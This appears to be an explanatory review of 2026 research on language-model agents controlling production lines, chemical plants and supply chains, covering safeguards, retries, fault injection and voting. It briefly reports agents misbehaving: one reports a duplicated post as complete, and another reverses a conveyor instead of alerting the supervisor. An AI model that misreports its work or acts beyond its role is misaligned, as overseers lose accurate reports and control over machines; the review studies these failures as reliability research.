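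With 13 teams and 11 questions, a moderate correlation could have gone unnoticed. Rankings for writing plans did carry over, with a correlation of 0.69 among 20 teams, although scores fell by 11 points on average. The best entries for carrying out plans mostly added safeguards around the existing agents, such as cleaning up bad outputs and falling back to another method after an error.

IBM's Condition Insight is a deployed system with a narrow role. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an evaluation of it on about 1,500 pieces of equipment at 14 sites. Ordinary software first condenses the meter readings and work orders into a summary. A language model then labels each machine "Normal", "Needs Attention" or "Not Enough Data" and explains why. The system only advises a person, who decides what to do.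 A substantial share of the machines were labeled "Not Enough Data", the equivalent of the right answer to scenario 507.

A separate program applies fixed rules to the same evidence and compares its label with the model's. The labels matched 70% of the time when the model had a general prompt and 91% when the prompt spelled out the rules. Changing the model made little difference. Since the rules can already produce the label, the model's main contribution is the explanation, which takes 15 to 30 seconds to generate. Practitioners estimated that gathering the same evidence by hand takes 20 to 30 minutes, though somebody still has to review the model's output. Agreement with the rules does not show whether the flagged machines needed attention. To find out, a plant would have to compare the labels with what technicians later found.

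## Language-model agents that command production machines

The maintenance agents in AssetOpsBench could read records and recommend repairs, but they could not control machines. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) let agents command simulated machines in closed-loop control. The team, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, modelled the simulation on a real demonstration line.

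The line makes a simple product, a plate holding up to five wooden blocks. A hexagonal conveyor links six stations. One station dispenses plates, and two others insert blocks. The remaining three inspect the products, remove the blocks from faulty ones and transfer finished ones to a delivery vehicle.

### From an order to a moving plate

An order passes through three protocols on its way to a machine:

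- **OPC UA** is an industrial standard through which a machine offers its data and its operations to other software.
- **Model Context Protocol (MCP)** is an open standard for describing tools to a language model and letting the model call them.
- **MQTT** is a lightweight messaging system in which programs publish messages under named topics, and a broker passes them to every program that subscribes to the topic.

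Suppose a customer orders a plate with five identical blocks. In the version of the system with an orchestrator, the order goes through these steps:

1. The orchestrator receives the order and a snapshot of the plant, which lists plate positions, blocks in stock and inspection results.
2. It publishes an MQTT message asking the plate station's agent for an empty plate.
3. That agent's language model chooses the tool PlacePlate from the list on its MCP server.
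4. The server turns the choice into an OPC UA call, and the station puts a plate on the belt.
5. The agent reports back over MQTT, and a separate program updates the snapshot.
6. The orchestrator, which also runs the conveyor, moves the plate one step at a time to an assembly station. The agent there loads the plate and inserts the blocks. Inspection and delivery follow in the same way.

This order needs at least 18 tool calls. Before each call to a language model, ordinary software removes any tool that could not physically work at that moment, such as the inspection tool when the plate is not in the inspection station.

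### Routine orders and hidden faults

Köhle and colleagues compared the orchestrator with two other arrangements. In one, the station agents worked as peers, each moving plates along the belt beside it. In the other, a single agent had every tool. All three arrangements used Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model, on one workstation, and each attempted nine orders ten times.

Six orders were routine, though some included complications such as an empty magazine or a second order running at the same time. The other three contained a fault that no machine reported.

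| Share of runs that filled the order | Orchestrator | Peers | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six routine orders | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| All blocks at one station are defective | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| A station reports inserting blocks but inserts none | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| A belt section reports moving a plate but does not | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| All nine orders | 87% | 93% | 93% |
| Average time per order | 279 s | 353 s | 163 s |

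The overall rates make the agents look more reliable than they are because two thirds of the orders were routine. On the three hidden faults, the orchestrator averaged 63% and the other two averaged 80%. Ten runs are also too few to establish high reliability, since ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as about 70%. But the largest gaps in the table, such as 20% against 100%, are too wide to be due to chance.

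When all the blocks at one station were defective, the orchestrator usually sent the plate back and forth between assembly and inspection until time ran out about 17 minutes later, without ever switching to the other assembly station. The single agent switched stations in all ten runs, although nobody had programmed a response to this fault.

The orchestrator found a route around the broken belt every time, but the single agent succeeded in only four runs. Köhle and colleagues suggest that the orchestrator did better because it only had to route plates and coordinate, whereas the single agent also handled assembly, inspection and delivery, all in one long history. This seems more likely than their other suggestion, that the orchestrator benefited from its view of the whole transport network, because the single agent had the same view.

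### Keeping a person in the loop

Xia connected agents to a laboratory production line through a digital twin. The agents received 50 requests in ordinary language, and 88% of their plans ran successfully and met the goal. A second test presented 100 situations on the line, each with one correct command. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, chose the correct command in every routine situation but in only 41% of the exceptions, such as missing parts and failed sensors.

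In one exception, a conveyor failed to move forward. The correct response was to alert the supervisor, but the model ordered the conveyor to run in reverse for two seconds to clear a possible jam. Human raters gave its reasoning three out of five for plausibility, so a supervisor asked to approve that command might well have agreed.

Training GPT-4o further on examples of the line's events and the right commands raised its score on exceptions to 100%, but a Mistral model's score fell from 19% to 9% after training. The percentages imply that only 32 of the situations were exceptions, so GPT-4o could still have a true error rate of up to about 9% on them. Xia warns that such training changes a model's behaviour on every input and recommends it only where the range of inputs is well understood, but exceptions are the inputs that a plant understands least.

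Xia therefore describes these systems as assistants, with a person reviewing their output and making the final decision. For simple, repetitive tasks, Xia considers ordinary PLC control more efficient and reliable.

Köhle and colleagues suggest a similar role as an alternative to live control. Agents would write a production program and test it in simulation, and an engineer would approve it before it ran on real machines. The researchers have not tested the approval step. A fixed program would also lose the main benefit of live agents, the ability to work around unforeseen faults.

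### Rejecting a proposal and asking for another

Software can also review an agent's commands. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) tested this in *OperAItor* on a simulated chemical plant that makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. Agents could start a spare pump, change the production rate or adjust a controller's target. They could not override the plant's 11 safety functions, six of which shut the plant down. A bad command could still cause lost production.

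The plant faced 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. With no agent, 18 of them ended in a shutdown. An agent could make up to four proposals per decision, and each rejection came with a reason. Vyas and Mercangöz compared five ways of checking the proposals:

| Check | Shutdowns, GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | Shutdowns, GPT-5 nano, decisions only on new events | Shutdowns, Llama 3.2 3B, decisions only on new events |
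|---|---|---|---|
| Valid command format only | 9 | 7 | 13 |
| Second call to the same model | 11 | 6 | 15 |
| 30-minute simulation | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules on evidence, authority and procedure | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Fixed rules plus simulation | 6 | 7 | 9 |

In one scenario, a drum that collects liquid from the column was leaking. Without simulation, the agent lowered the drum's target level, which made the controller draw out even more liquid. The plant shut down 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes with no agent. With simulation, the system reduced production and the flow from the drum back to the column, which kept the plant running until the leak ended.

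With GPT-5 nano, the simulation and the fixed rules prevented more shutdowns when the model could intervene every five minutes than when it acted only on new events, perhaps because frequent intervention gives an agent more chances to do harm. But the two set-ups also differed in how they diagnosed faults and explained rejections. Each combination ran only once, so differences of one or two shutdowns mean little. Runs with two other small models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, had seven or eight shutdowns regardless of the check used.

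Llama 3.2 3B's shutdowns fell from 13 to 7 with the rules, but blocking bad commands may explain little of the improvement. Without the rules, the model did nothing in the four simplest scenarios, in which one pump had failed and a spare was available. With them, it started the spare within two and a half minutes, possibly because it had to fill in a structured record for each proposal.

The simulation was also an exact copy of the plant, including the current fault. A real digital twin would sometimes model the plant or the fault incorrectly. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends continuing to compare predicted and actual behaviour while a slow change takes effect, which would help reveal such errors.

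Rejecting a model's proposed action helps only if the model can then find a better one. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) simulated a reactor with its cooling valve stuck almost closed. GPT-4.1-mini recovered in all ten runs, after about two rejections on average. The older GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four runs, but never after the simulation had rejected its first proposal. For four condenser failures in the *OperAItor* plant, no single permitted action that Vyas and Mercangöz tried would have kept the plant within its limits, so the right response was to call for help.

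### Stale state and shared machines

A language model takes seconds to choose a command, and the plant can change in that time, so the agent may act on outdated data.

To test how much the plant snapshot matters, Köhle and colleagues ran the single agent without it, so the agent had to work out the plant's state from its own history. The success rate fell from 93% to 88%, a difference of four or five runs in 90. They did not test an outdated snapshot, which could be worse than a missing one because an agent might trust it.

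The simulated factory also supplied the information for the snapshot. In a real plant, a snapshot built from the machines' own "done" messages would include any false report. The plant would need an independent sensor, such as a light beam across the belt, to detect that a plate had not moved.

Removing impossible tools from the list is a useful check on the machine's state, but it happens before the model chooses a tool. A stronger check would attach a condition to the command, such as "fill tank 4 only if it is empty and not being cleaned". The machine's controller could read its sensors just before executing the command and reject it if the condition was false.

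Two agents can claim the same machine at once even when both have accurate information. The usual remedy is a lock, which gives one agent exclusive use of the machine. The lock should expire so that an agent that crashes does not block the machine indefinitely, and the controller should reject any commands that arrive from that agent after the lock expires. In the Stuttgart engine plant, each machine's own agent controlled its queue, which served a similar purpose.

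Köhle and colleagues describe only one lock. It makes an agent handle messages one at a time, so that two arriving together do not garble its history, but it does not reserve a machine. Their test with two simultaneous orders succeeded in 90% to 100% of runs, but they did not deliberately make two agents compete for one machine.

### A command repeated after a lost reply

If an agent sends a command and gets no reply, either the command or the reply may have been lost. The agent must repeat a lost command, but repeating one that was received may cause harm. The PlacePlate command, for example, carries no order number, so a station cannot tell a repeated request from a request for a second plate.

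Checking whether a command took effect before retrying it reduces the risk of a duplicate but does not remove it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) gives an example in which Claude Opus 5.5 had to publish an announcement on LinkedIn. The request timed out, so the agent looked at the recent posts before trying again. The first request took effect after that check, producing a duplicate, and the agent reported the task complete.

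A safer method is to make the command idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. Some commands, such as "set the temperature to 72 °C", are already idempotent. Others, such as "raise the temperature by 5 °C", need an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same on every retry so that the receiver can ignore repeats. In another run in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, such a key made a blind retry safe.

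*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent, the action, its content and a block of time. This could cause trouble on a production line, because two genuine requests for a plate in the same block would have the same key, and a retry that crossed into the next block would have a new one. A key based on the order and step number would avoid both problems.

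Zhou and colleagues tested retries combined with the removal of duplicate messages. When messages were lost or arrived twice, this combination raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. Their tasks did not involve machines, and a machine's controller would have to keep the keys used to detect duplicates even after a restart.

### A model too slow for the process

In Köhle and colleagues' simplest orchestrated order, the agents took about four seconds per tool call, which may be fast enough to route plates but too slow to control a steam valve.

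Even in slower processes, an agent can respond too late. Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant during each decision, so their results do not include the effects of delay. In their fastest scenario, the plant shuts down 6.9 minutes after a pump fails. Mistral 7B with the simulation check took an average of 6.75 minutes per decision, which would leave nine seconds for detecting the fault and for the spare pump to take effect. GPT-5 nano with the fixed rules took 28 seconds.

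With GPT-5 nano and the simulation check, the simulator accounted for 117 of the 147 minutes spent on decisions, so a faster language model would not always fix slow decisions. To save time, a plant could simulate a shorter period or run several proposals in parallel.

The remedy for any remaining delay is a time limit with a fallback that needs no language model. The fallback may be to leave the existing controllers as they are, switch to a preset safe operating point or shut down. The system must also discard any answer that arrives after the limit, because the plant has changed since the request.

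In the reactor tests in *From Detection to Action*, a fixed policy took over after five rejections, and Vyas and colleagues counted those runs as failures of the agent. They report results for this limit but not for a model that stops responding. Complete runs took about 30 to 55 seconds on average, and Vyas and colleagues rule out the method for processes that need a response in milliseconds.

### Testing the remedies by fault injection

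These failures depend on timing, so they may not appear in months of ordinary testing. Engineers use fault injection to cause them deliberately. A small program placed between two parts of the system delays, drops, repeats or alters the data they exchange. Engineers then compare the run with one in which the program changed nothing.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* describes such a program for the connection between an agent and its MCP tools. The average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 under a mix of faults based on reports from public software projects. A model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger a share of its score than one with 20 billion. About 91% of the entries in the fault mix were permanent, so some tasks may have been impossible to complete. The results suggest that a larger model does not replace fault handling, but they are weaker evidence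 of how often agents would fail in a plant.

Comparing remedies fairly requires testing each one against the same faults. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) does this with a repeatable schedule of faults, including timeouts and stale information. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) marks each injected fault in the trace, so engineers can see what happened after it.

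The trace matters because a run can end with the correct result even after a check has failed. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, an agent accepted wrong evidence in 97% of runs, but every run succeeded because a second route supplied the right evidence.

A plant could test the four remedies as follows, first in simulation and then on idle equipment:

| Fault to inject | The remedy works if | Evidence so far |
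|---|---|---|
| Move a plate after the agent has read its position | The controller refuses the command and the agent reads the position again | Köhle and colleagues tested a missing snapshot. The last-moment check is a proposal. |
| Have two agents request one machine, then freeze the agent that gets it | Only one agent has control at a time, and the lock passes on when it expires | Machine locks are a proposal in this setting. |
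| Drop the command in one run, and the reply in another | The machine acts exactly once in both | Zhou and colleagues tested retries without duplicates, but not on machines. |
| Hold back the model's answer until after the time limit | The fallback takes over in time and the late answer has no effect | Vyas and colleagues tested a fallback after repeated rejections, in simulation. |

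## Ordering agents in a supply chain

A group of agents can become unstable even when no command is lost, late or plainly wrong. In a supply chain, each company orders stock from the next. Every order may be reasonable given what the company knows, but the factory at the far end can still swing between overtime and idleness.

Business schools teach this with the Beer Game, a simulation from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, a player ships what the customer below has ordered, as far as stock allows, and then orders more from the supplier above, except that the factory orders its own production. Deliveries take about two weeks, the players cannot talk, and only the retailer sees what drinkers buy. Each case in stock costs 0.50 a week and each case owed costs 1.00. In the usual version, drinkers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and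 then 8 a week.

That one step can send the factory's orders far above 8. Order swings grow as they move up the chain, a pattern called the bullwhip effect. In *The Bullwhip Effect*, Chen, Drezner and colleagues trace the term to executives at Procter & Gamble. Babies used the company's nappies at a steady rate, but retailers' orders fluctuated and wholesalers' orders fluctuated more.

### How much a sensible rule amplifies demand

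*Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (Chen, Drezner and colleagues, 2000) calculates the size of the effect for companies that follow a common ordering rule. Each week, a company orders enough to bring its stock, including goods on the way, up to *L* times the average weekly demand over the last *p* weeks. *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information* (Simchi-Levi) states that *L* is the delivery time in weeks plus one. With *L* = 2, goods ordered at the end of week 1 arrive at the start of week 3.

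An order replaces what the company has just sold and adds any change in the target. When the average moves forward a week, it gains the newest sales figure and loses the oldest, so

order = *D*ₙₑᵥᵥ + (*L*/*p*)(*D*ₙₑᵥᵥ − *D*ₒₗ𝒹)

If demand in different weeks is independent, the variance of the orders divided by the variance of demand is

(1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)² = 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

With *L* = 2 and *p* = 4, the ratio is at least 2.5. It is higher if the company also adjusts its safety stock each week, because that adds variation.

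The next company up treats these orders as its own demand and amplifies them again, so over four stages the ratio is at least 2.5⁴, or about 39. If every company forecasts from customer sales instead, the four values of *L* add up to 8 and the ratio is 1 + 16/4 + 128/16 = 13. The table shows both methods for a chain where weekly sales have just risen from 4 to 8.

| | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
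|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next order, each forecasting from the orders it receives | 10 | 13 | 17.5 | 24.25 |
| Next order, all forecasting from customer sales | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Variance ratio, forecasting from orders received | 2.5 | at least 6.25 | at least 15.6 | at least 39 |
| Variance ratio, forecasting from customer sales | 2.5 | 5 | 8.5 | 13 |

The calculation lets companies return unwanted stock for free, so an order can be negative. Chen and colleagues report that this made little difference in simulations.

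Shared sales data therefore reduce the bullwhip effect but do not remove it. Averaging demand over a longer period can help as much. With *p* = 8, the minimum over four stages falls from 39 to about 7 even without sharing, but the companies then respond more slowly to a real change in demand. A company that never revises its target passes demand on unchanged, which works only while average demand stays the same.

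### Language models against student teams

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents play all four roles in the Beer Game. Over 20 weeks, agents using GPT-5 mini averaged a total cost of 2,142, compared with 3,207 for teams of Georgia Tech students. Agents using the older GPT-4o mini averaged 7,093. The lowest average was 652, from a small Qwen model with shared sales data and a spending limit. The paper's headline saving of 80% comes from this result, which is attributed to Qwen-3 4B in the text but to Qwen2.5 3B in the detailed results.

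A few disastrous games pulled up the students' average cost, so it is a poor guide to how they usually played. The median team spent 1,735, less than GPT-5 mini's average. Long and colleagues excluded one game that cost 208,920, which would have made the students' average far higher. The best agents spent about 62% less than the median team.

The students' worst games also cost much more than the agents'. In the 25-week version, one team spent 79,879 and another 14,755, while the worst of 30 GPT-5 mini runs cost 8,644. An operator might reasonably prefer GPT-5 mini to the students because its worst run cost less, even though the typical student team did well.

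However, companies usually rely on software that applies a formula, rather than on students, to place their orders. The study did not include such a formula for comparison.

### The same game, played again

Repeated runs of the Beer Game used the same customer demand and instructions, but their costs varied widely:

| Agents, 25-week game | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Standard deviation as share of average |
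|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after joint training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

In a supply chain, when one agent's orders vary between repeated runs, the input to the next agent varies too. Long and colleagues call the growth of this variation "agent bullwhip". With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders in a given week differed little between runs, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The variation also grew over the weeks, because early differences changed the stock and backlog the agents faced later.

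The variance of an order has two parts:

Var(order) = variance due to demand + average variance when demand is fixed

To isolate the second part, Long and colleagues held demand at 4 cases a week in every run. Orders still became more variable up the chain. Having each agent answer 10 or 100 times and take the most common answer did not help, probably because the model kept repeating the same poor policy, such as overreacting to a backlog.

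The worst of 30 runs is a useful measure, but a later run can cost more. If the runs are independent and conditions stay the same, the next run has a 1 in 31 chance of costing more than all 30. A company using such agents for 100 separate products should expect about three of them to exceed that worst cost in a comparable period.

Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, found even larger differences with newer small models. Agents running on GPT-6 Luna played a game with a fire at the supplier's plant twice, with the same demand cards. The supplier's variance ratio was 8 in one run and 134 in the other. With only three sets of cards, Amar could not tell how the fire itself affected the agents.

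### Newer models against a formula

*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) compared four recent models with a formula in a supply chain of a retailer, wholesaler, importer and overseas factory. The formula used fixed stock targets that the researchers had tuned in advance. In normal weather, ordering with GPT-6.1 Terra cost 4% more than ordering with the formula. The difference was 16% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 44% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

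None of the four chains showed a bullwhip effect in normal weather. Their orders varied less than customer demand at every stage. The agents knew the distribution of demand, which did not change, so they did not need to adjust their orders to a changing forecast. The stable distribution also favoured the formula, whose fixed targets would be wrong if demand shifted. The Claude chains were expensive mainly because they held more stock.

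Amar's three small models amplified swings in demand, with variance ratios from 7 to 25 at the retailer and from 13 to 179 at the supplier. A common cause was ordering in batches. In one typical sequence, a GPT-6 Luna retailer ordered nothing in five of twelve periods and between 12 and 24 units in the others, although splitting the orders would have cost nothing extra. A formula that kept updating its forecast also did badly, with a ratio of 41 at the supplier even without a fire, so replacing the agents with a formula solves the problem only if the formula is stable.

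### Sharing data

When Long and colleagues gave every agent the current week's customer sales, costs fell by 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick and 7% for Qwen. Adding five weeks of history and a volatility analysis helped GPT-4o mini even more, but the newer models did worse with these additions than with the current week's sales alone.

The evidence on sharing stock levels conflicts. Long and colleagues found little benefit and sometimes a larger bullwhip effect. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that sharing reduced order variance for all four models tested, from 31.4 to 13.7 on average with GPT-5. The agents in that study already knew the distribution of demand, so the other companies' stock levels may have been the most useful information they lacked.

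Jiang and colleagues also replaced one agent at a time with a stronger reasoning model. When the upgraded agent was the wholesaler, distributor or factory, its own costs fell, but the chain's total cost rose above its level with four weaker agents. Each agent had been told to minimise its own costs, so the stronger model was following its instructions. Sharing stock data removed the problem. A company that measures only its own costs when testing a new ordering agent could miss harm to its suppliers and customers.

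### Limiting orders and training together

A spending limit prevents the panic buying that follows a shortage. It reduced 20-week costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for Qwen. Over 25 weeks, it reduced Qwen's average cost by 22% and its worst-case cost by 45%.

In the 25-week test, the limit was twice the total customer demand, which the researchers knew because they had set the demand themselves. A real company would have to estimate demand, and if demand grew to more than twice the estimate, the limit would cause shortages. A limit can also be too loose to prevent large swings in orders. In Amar's games, no order could exceed one truckload of 60 units, which was five times the average demand of 12.

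Long and colleagues trained one Qwen model on simulated games from all four positions, then gave each company its own copy. This led to a lower average cost than the limit did, and a slightly lower worst-case cost. Training a separate model for each company, using only that company's costs, gave worse results than no training.

The researchers attribute this difference to the use of system-wide cost data, but their most successful joint version also scored each agent on its own costs. Learning from all four positions may have mattered more than the choice of score. Either way, the companies would have to pool data for training, and all four agents would share any flaw the model learned, a common-cause failure.

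### A coordinator that everyone depends on

In Long and colleagues' tests, a central orchestrator saw the whole chain and supplied the shared sales figures, but placed no orders. The individual agents had more authority than those in the centralised teams that Kim and colleagues tested, but they all still relied on the orchestrator for these figures. Long and colleagues did not test what happens when the orchestrator fails.

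Suppose the coordinator reports sales of 8 cases in a week when drinkers bought 4, and all four companies use the false figure in their forecasts. Under the ordering rule with *L* = 2 and *p* = 4, each company raises its target by 2 cases. The increases add up along the chain, so the factory makes 12 cases instead of 4. Four weeks later, the false figure drops out of the averages and the rule gives an order of −4, so in practice the factory makes nothing.

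Even accurate central information can make agents overreact together. Joo and colleagues gave all four companies the same warning that a typhoon had a 50% chance of closing the import port, and updated it to 70% or 30% four days later. The probabilities were correct. Only the importer received goods through the port. The best simple response was for the importer alone to order a little extra, which reduced expected costs by about 1%.

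The warning raised the average cost of all four language-model chains, although for the two GPT models the increase could have been due to chance. With Sonnet 5.5, costs rose on all ten demand patterns. The retailer and wholesaler in that chain also stocked up, each explaining that a possible closure justified a small buffer. When the port closed after the warning had risen to 70%, the wholesaler's orders drained the importer's stock, and the importer's backlog was three times what it would have been without a warning. A coordinator could avoid some of this by telling each company what the news means for its own position, instead of sending everyone the same message.

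A service that stops responding can do harm without anyone noticing. In Amar's first round, 8 of GPT-6 Luna's 288 calls failed because the agents together exceeded their account's request limit. The software recorded each failure as an order of zero, so the suppliers could not tell a customer whose call had failed from one with enough stock.

A better system would mark a missing decision as missing and switch to a simple rule, such as ordering whatever the customer below just ordered. In Amar's games without a fire, companies that always followed this rule met all customer demand without amplifying it. The rule never rebuilds lost stock, though, so it suits a short outage better than a long disruption.

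## Three models voting on chemical hazards

A company that does not trust one agent's answer can ask three agents and take the majority. Engineers have long done this with hardware and call it triple modular redundancy. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with agents reading chemical hazard records. The European Chemicals Agency lists hazard statements for each substance as short codes, such as H225 for a highly flammable liquid and vapour. If an agent left that code out, a plant might store the liquid near a source of heat.

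In the pipeline Tunctürk and colleagues built, one agent finds the substance's page on the agency's website, a second turns the page into images, and a third reads the images and lists the codes. They gave the third job to three 2025 models at once, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The Qwen model is a small open-weight model of the kind companies run on their own computers. The system kept each code that at least two models reported. An answer counted as correct only if its full set of codes matched the agency's.

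### From test runs to a system interval

The method starts with the operational profile, the mix of inputs a system meets in use. If inputs of kind *k* make up a share *p*ₖ of use, and the agent fails on a proportion *θ*ₖ of them, then its probability of failure on demand (the chance that it fails when called upon once) is

*P* = *p*₁*θ*₁ + *p*₂*θ*₂ + …

Tunctürk and colleagues assumed that 20% of requests would concern substances with one hazard statement and 80% substances with several. With that mix, an agent that never failed on the first kind but failed on 10% of the second would have an 8% probability of failure. For a company with the opposite mix, the same agent would have a 2% probability of failure.

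In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) therefore argues that a reliability claim must name the user as well as the model. In one of Zhao's examples, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user who asked four questions of the first kind for every one of the second would get correct answers 84% of the time, while a user with the opposite mix would get them 62% of the time.

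A company can estimate its profile from a log of past use. If *m* of *M* logged inputs are of a given kind, the expected share of that kind is between *m*/(*M* + *s*) and (*m* + *s*)/(*M* + *s*), where *s* is the weight given to prior opinion. With *s* = 2, two inputs out of ten give a range of 17% to 33%, while 200 out of 1,000 give 20.0% to 20.2%. Tunctürk and colleagues had no log, so they declared the 20/80 split.

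The next step estimates each agent's failure rate, using a method from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025). An assessor begins with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with test results. Suppose one assessor's prior belief is equivalent to having seen one failure in ten earlier runs, and another's to having seen five in ten. After 70 new runs without a failure, their estimates are 1/80, or 1.3%, and 5/80, or 6.3%. Since neither starting belief is obviously right, the method uses many starting beliefs and reports the range of estimates.

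This range leaves out random variation in the test runs, so it understates the real uncertainty. GPT-5-mini had no failures in 70 runs on substances with several statements, and its published range ends at 2.6%. An ordinary 95% confidence limit would be 4.2%, even if all 70 runs were independent.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues designed the method for models that start each task afresh, and they exclude agent workflows in which one task affects the next. The hazard pipeline starts afresh for each substance, so extending the method to it is reasonable. Extending it to an agent that runs a production line all day would be harder to defend.

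### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

The third step uses a fault tree to work out how the agents' failures combine. A fault tree starts from a failure of the whole system and works down, through AND and OR conditions, to failures of the parts. In the tree for the vote, the system fails if the voting program fails or if at least two of the three models fail.

Tunctürk and colleagues calculated the probabilities with a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which each event's probability depends on the events that feed into it. A basic fault tree treats each condition as all or nothing, whereas a network can include partial effects. Suppose a reading agent is wrong 10% of the time, and a checking agent misses 30% of its errors and changes 1% of its correct readings to wrong ones. The system then gives a wrong answer 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 3.9% of the time. The network can also be used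 to trace a wrong answer back to its likely source. In this example, the chance that the reading agent made the original mistake is 3.0/3.9, or 77%.

*Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (Custers and Aslansefat, 2026) applied a Bayesian network to an actuarial workflow to find which agent's task added the most uncertainty. It estimated each agent's uncertainty from the probabilities the model assigned to the words it generated. Those probabilities measure the model's confidence, which can be high even when the model is wrong. Test results, which the hazard study used, are a sounder basis for these estimates when a company has them.

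The vote cannot correct errors made in earlier steps. If the first agent opens the page for the wrong substance, all three readers may accurately report the codes on that page and agree on the wrong answer. If the first two steps together fail 2% of the time and the vote fails 2.8% of the time, the chain formula gives a failure rate of 1 − 0.98 × 0.972 = 4.7%. Tunctürk and colleagues used saved copies of the right pages, so their results cover only the reading and the vote.

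Finally, they ran the network once with every agent at the low end of its range and once with every agent at the high end. They weighted the results by the operational profile to get an interval for the whole system.

### The arithmetic of a vote

If three agents fail independently with probability *p*, at least two of them fail with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

With *p* = 10%, this is 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%, so the vote removes nearly three quarters of the failures.

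Agents that share instructions, sources or training data may fail for the same reason. Suppose each agent fails 10% of the time, and half of those failures have a shared cause, such as an ambiguous instruction that misleads all three. The shared cause then makes the vote fail 5% of the time. In the other 95% of cases, each agent fails independently with probability (0.10 − 0.05)/0.95 = 5.26%, and at least two fail 0.80% of the time. The vote's total failure rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0080 = 5.8%.

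The program that counts the votes can also fail, for example by treating "H225" and "H 225" as different codes. If it fails 1% of the time, the total failure rate becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.058 = 6.7%.

| Arrangement | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| One agent | 10% |
| Three independent agents, perfect voter | 2.8% |
| Half of each agent's failures have a shared cause | 5.8% |
| The same, with a voter that fails 1% of the time | 6.7% |

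Adding more agents would reduce only the independent part of the failure rate. The rate in the last row would stay above 5.95% however many agents there are, because the shared cause and the voter together contribute that much.

Agents of unequal quality raise another difficulty, because two weak agents can outvote a strong one. Let *b*, *m* and *w* be the failure rates of the best, middle and worst agents, and assume that they fail independently. The vote corrects the best agent when it is wrong and the other two are right, and overrules it wrongly when it is right and the other two are wrong. The vote therefore beats the best agent only if

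*b*(1 − *m*)(1 − *w*) > (1 − *b*)*mw*

If the two weaker agents fail 10% and 40% of the time, the vote improves on the best agent only if that agent fails more than about 6.9% of the time.

### Results on nine substances

Each model read the records of nine substances ten times, which made 270 calls. Three Gemini calls never got through.

| | Failures, one statement | Failures, several statements | Interval for probability of failure | Chance of ten correct answers in a row |
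|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05–3.6% | 69–99.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2–12.6% | 26–42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9–37.7% | 1–2% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | – | – | 3.6–6.2% | 53–70% |
| Vote, from its observed results | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2–5.0% | 60–89% |

The vote was far better than Qwen and better than Gemini, but it did not clearly beat GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini did not fail on any substance with several statements. Given how often Gemini and Qwen failed on those substances, the vote would have helped only if GPT-5-mini had failed more than 7.8% of the time. A company that knows which model is best should probably use that model. The vote is more useful to a company that does not know, or that fears its chosen model will get worse.

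The calculated and observed intervals for the vote overlap, which is mildly encouraging for the method. But both come from the same runs, so the overlap does not show that the method can predict results on new substances.

The calculation assumed that the models fail independently. If they did, Gemini and Qwen should have failed together in about three of the 70 runs with several statements, but they never did. This is weak evidence about correlation, because Gemini's failures all came from one substance and Qwen's from three others. If each model's failing substances had been picked at random from the seven, the chance of no overlap would still have been 4 in 7.

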